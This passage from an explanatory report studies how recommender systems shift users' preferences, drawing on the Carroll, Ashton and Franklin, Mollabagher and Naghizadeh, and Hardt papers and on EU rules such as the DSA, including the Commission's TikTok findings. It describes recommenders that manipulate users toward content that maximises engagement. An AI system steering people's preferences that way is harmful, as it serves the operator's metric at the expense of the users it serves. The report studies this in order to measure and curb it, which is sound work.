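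| Value of the chosen items to the user | Long-horizon | Myopic | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their actual preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| With their initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| With preferences shaped by random recommendations | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

On the combined score, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, and the penalty lowered this by about 30%, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

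The penalised recommender was likely to do best in this comparison because its training maximised the same combined score. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, since neither trained on that score. Both moved users in the same direction, but the long-horizon one moved them much further.

The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to train on the network's imitation of its users instead, which worked nearly as well in the simulation. A penalised long-horizon recommender trained that way scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It still ranked the two correctly, but a company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above a fixed threshold could have approved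 the unpenalised one by mistake.

### The random baseline and the choice model

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people's tastes under a recommender with the tastes they would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so they use random recommendations as a substitute. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users' tastes in roughly the opposite direction from the two unpenalised recommenders.

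A baseline of random recommendations depends on what is in the catalogue. If 80% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, most of the recommendations will be gossip, and any resulting taste for gossip will count as natural. Without a recommender, people would search for things or ask their friends, which is very different from seeing a random list.

The other baseline, no change, counts even welcome changes as shifts. Carroll and colleagues' *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a news recommender that keeps someone informed. Using both baselines avoids relying entirely on either one, but the list of safe shifts will never be complete, so the penalty also discourages some harmless or welcome changes.

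The choice model is harder to check, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between two kinds of story, and picks kind A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is how much more they like A and $\beta$ is how consistently they choose what they like. If they pick A 73% of the time at first and 98% of the time a month later, $\beta d$ has risen from 1 to 4. They may like A four times as much as before relative to the alternative, or their tastes may be the same and their choices more consistent. A designer who assumed that $\beta$ was constant would find a preference shift in both cases.

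Carroll and colleagues tested their method with one incorrect choice model, and the method's estimates of preferences were still nearly as good as possible. The incorrect model also predicted choices less well, so they suggest that designers could treat poor predictions as a warning sign. This would not help in the example, where both explanations predict the same choices. Designers could do without a choice model by tracking only behaviour, but then they could not tell whether preferences had changed.

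### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither method separates changes people welcome from changes they don't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so many dishes contain them. This person would welcome a recipe app that gradually gave them a taste for mushrooms. Farquhar and colleagues' method would give the app no incentive to do this, and Carroll and colleagues' method might penalise the app for doing it.

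Ashton and Franklin argue that recommenders should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and also dislike that about themselves. People also care how their preferences change. They may be glad to acquire a taste through their own reading but object if a company deliberately produced the same taste in them.

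A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone could ask for permission before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about content in advance. The recommender could also tell users what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be a steadier guide than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy.

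Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change them first and so obtain permission for its other changes to people's preferences. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences can also change without manipulation. For example, a serious illness can change what kind of person someone wants to be.

The answer may also depend on when the recommender asks. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, asking permission in advance would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but leave Diana without the exercise nudges she would later be glad of. Asking afterwards would allow Diana's nudges but fail to protect Bob.

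Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. A warning about preference change would have to describe how a system would change a particular person's preferences, whereas a film classification only describes what is in the film. Predicting that change would take a model much like Carroll and colleagues', and its choice model would be open to the same doubts. Asking people afterwards whether a system has changed them is also unreliable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that people may misunderstand how the system works, and that the question itself can make them more likely to say yes.

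Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the manipulation and understand how it works. On their view, a platform that explained its methods would still need its users' permission. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which would suggest that disclosure is enough to prevent it.

### Users who resist recommendations

People can also limit a recommender's influence over them by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user whose opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' current opinions and the position of the recommended item. If the user doesn't click, the average leaves out the item. A "reactive" user checks after every step how far their opinion has moved from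 the original. If it has moved by more than they will tolerate, they divide their chance of clicking by a fixed number.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the original opinion, 0.2 for friends and 0.5 for the recommendation. The user's original opinion is 0, and the platform always recommends items at 1. First suppose the user has no friends, so the 0.2 goes to their own previous opinion. If they click on everything, their opinion settles at 0.63, and if they click half the time, it averages 0.36 in the long run. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero if constant clicking would push their opinion past the limit. Their opinion then returns to 0.

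Friends make this protection incomplete. If the user's friends also start at 0 but click on everything, their opinions settle at 0.63. The reactive user's opinion then settles at 0.25, even if the user clicks on nothing, because the friends pass on part of the platform's influence.

A user who resists also loses whatever the content was worth to them. In the example without friends, suppose every click is worth 1 and the user weighs this benefit against the distance their opinion has moved. In the long run, resisting is better for them only if they give the benefit of clicking less than about 38% of the weight. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a similar result for limited periods, so resisting can leave a user better off before they give up the platform entirely.

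The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no data from real users. The opinion returns to its starting point because the model assumes a constant pull toward it. The model also assumes that people know exactly how far their opinions have moved, which would be hard to judge after months of gradual change. A reactive user treats all change as unwelcome, so they would also stop reading articles that had persuaded them with good evidence.

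### Performative power

Regulators and researchers outside a company usually can't see how it trains its recommender. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring how much a platform could change its users, which doesn't require knowing what the recommender's objective is or whether it achieves it. Let $z(u)$ be some fact about user $u$, such as how many minutes of radical content they watch each day. Let $z_f(u)$ be what that would become if the platform made the change $f$ to its algorithm. The platform's performative power over a population $\mathcal{U}$ is

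$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

This measure is the average distance that users would move under the available change that would move them most. Movements in opposite directions don't cancel out, so if a new ranking led half the users to watch ten more minutes a day and the other half ten fewer, the average distance would be ten minutes.

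The effect of any single change gives a lower limit on the platform's power, so researchers don't have to test every possible change. In the sleep-reminder campaign, for instance, promoting certain videos raised late-night use by 14.75%, so the platform's power over late-night use was at least that large among the users in the experiment. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of an item's position on the screen in the same way, which would let researchers reuse results from existing studies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that researchers can use the measure to predict whether a platform could plausibly cause a given change and to assess the effects of something it has already done.

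Performative power also limits how much a company can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with low performative power can do little better than fit its model to the data it already has. In their simplified market, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Two competing companies with interchangeable services can have none, because users can switch.

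The measure describes a platform's ability to steer people, so a high figure doesn't show that the platform has steered anyone or that the effect would be harmful. The result also depends on what the researchers measure. A platform that can change how long people watch a genre can't necessarily change how much they like it, and a study of preferences would again need some way to infer them from behaviour.

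### European rules

The main European Union law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to a European Parliament summary, very large online platforms and search engines must offer users the option of recommendations that do not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate characteristics such as a person's interests. The law also prohibits misleading interfaces, known as "dark patterns". Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains that if platforms offer a choice of settings, users must be able to change them easily at any time.

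A feed without profiling can't adapt to one person's history, which weakens the loop that narrowed Ana's interests. It can still influence people, for example by showing everyone the same popular items, and it helps only those who select it. In guidelines from September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises platforms to present both options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. Platforms should also not keep collecting personal data for profiling while someone is using the feed without it.

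Campaigners say large platforms fall short of this. In April 2025, the German Society for Civil Rights (GFF) filed a complaint alleging that Instagram and Facebook make the alternative feed unintuitive to select and don't let users set it as the default. European Digital Rights (EDRi) made a similar complaint about YouTube in March 2026.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommenders create. In November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken these rules. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more TikTok's "For You" feed recommends similar ones. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately and failed to take effective measures against it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make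 TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). To establish these breaches, the Commission would not need to prove that TikTok's training rewarded changing people, or that anyone's preferences had changed.

In an earlier preliminary finding on addictive design, from February 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, including by adapting its recommender and phasing out infinite scroll. The Commission also said that the finding did not prejudge the outcome of the investigation.

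Rules on manipulation go beyond the DSA. Ashton and Franklin note that the EU's AI Act makes some algorithmic manipulation illegal. On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which it presents in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) as a way to tackle unfair commercial practices online. Stanciuc reports in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the proposal would blacklist dark patterns and give people an off switch for addictive features. It is not yet law. The day after publication, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had still to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

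An off switch, such as the option of a feed without profiling, protects only the people who use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the EU proposal's new bans on manipulative design but argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.
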